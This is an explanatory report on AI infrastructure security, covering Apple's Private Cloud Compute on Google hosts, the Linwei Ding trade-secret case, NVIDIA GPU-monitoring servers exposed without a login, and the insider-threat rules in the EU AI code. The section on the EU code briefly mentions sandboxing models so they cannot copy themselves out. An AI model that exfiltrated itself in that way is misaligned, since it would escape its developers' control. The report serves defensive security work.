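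Apple publishes a hash of each software release in a public log that it can't alter without detection. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attestation reports match an entry in this log. If Apple added a tool for spying on users, it would have to publish that software. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging the hash to publish the full software, so a harmful release could run for weeks before researchers could examine it.

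Researchers can run Apple's Private Cloud Compute software in a virtual environment. SecurityWeek reports that Apple has also released source code for important parts, including the program that filters logs. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, and its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists attacks that use internal access among those Apple wants reported. Ernst & Young's audit, published with Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), covers the year to April 2026 and examines the system that prepares servers for service.

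In 2026 Apple began running some of this work on Google's hosts. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the ban on privileged access covers everything from the firmware and host operating system to the application. Apple approves the software, keeps a ledger of the hardware, and uses chips from two independent vendors to attest to the components that could leak the most. Apple warned that the protections would reach full strength only gradually during a summer preview.

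Google's hosts therefore operate under restrictions set by a tenant, Apple, that few other customers could negotiate. The design protects users' requests from Apple and Google, but its published guarantees do not cover theft of the weights by Apple's staff. A company that wants to protect its weights from its own engineers could adopt the same login restrictions, but would need separate controls on the systems where it trains and stores its models.

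### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied confidential documents to a personal Google Cloud account for about a year, starting in May 2022. He was planning a company in China that would build systems for training large models. According to his 2024 indictment, he avoided immediate detection by pasting material into a notes program on his work laptop, saving it as PDF files and uploading them.

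The documents described Google's AI chips, GPU systems, network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Prosecutors said at trial that Ding moved more than 500 files (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*), but a 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) puts the total at about 14,000 pages. None of these accounts lists model weights, customers' data or encryption keys among the stolen material.

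In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026)). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)) because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the trade secret thefts.

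Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Controls on host access would not have stopped Ding, because he copied documents that his job let him open. His lawyers argued that many other employees and contractors could open them too. Narrower permissions and alerts on uploads to personal accounts would have been more relevant. Prosecutors said that an intern used Ding's badge at the office while he was in China. Operator logs have the same weakness as badge records, since they record which credential was used but can't prove who used it.

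### GPU monitoring without a password

Some management systems are open to people with no credentials. Between March and May 2026, the security company Lava scanned the internet four times and found more than 2,000 servers that exposed NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, a program that reports the condition of GPUs. None of the servers required a login, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*. The servers exposed data on more than 12,000 GPUs, worth about $100 million, at nearly 300 organisations.

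Anyone could read each GPU's model, identifier, temperature, memory use, power use and errors. Lava also found 12,096 servers where another program, Node Exporter, published details of the network cards used in AI clusters, including firmware versions. Some also revealed their operating system and kernel versions.

This information can help an attacker find a server with a known flaw or tell when a large job is running. The amount of GPU memory in use might hint at a model's size, but it doesn't reveal what the memory contains. Lava's findings don't show that anyone could read weights or prompts, or log in to the servers.

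About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging pages that an attacker could use to crash the program by exhausting its memory. The attack stops the operator from seeing GPU faults and may slow work on the same host. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* emphasises the possible disruption, but neither report describes an outage. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10 and published a bulletin on 28 July. Version 4.8.2 fixes the flaw, but operators still need a firewall to keep strangers from reading the ordinary measurements.

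It was often unclear who was responsible for securing the servers. The largest group of exposed servers belonged to customers of the GPU cloud Voltage Park, which confirmed that customers had installed all 71 of the exposed DCGM Exporters there. A provider that blocks the monitoring ports from the internet by default would protect customers who don't realise that securing them is their job.

### Insider threats in the EU's code

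The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security chapter applies to the most capable models. To guard against insider threats, developers who sign it agree to:

- check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, or the systems that control access to them;
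- train staff to recognise and report insider threats;
- run models in sandboxes that make it harder for a model to copy itself out;
- check training data for signs of tampering.

The code also asks developers to limit access to the people and software that need it, and to review that access at least every six months. Developers may use other measures that achieve the same security goals.

These commitments bind the developer but not the cloud provider whose hosts it rents. On an ordinary host, the provider's administrators could read the weights, so a developer that takes the code seriously should extend background checks to them by contract or use hosts that block their access. Background checks alone offer limited protection, because they don't stop an attacker with stolen credentials, and a check at hiring would probably not have caught Ding, who began copying Google's files three years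 after he joined.
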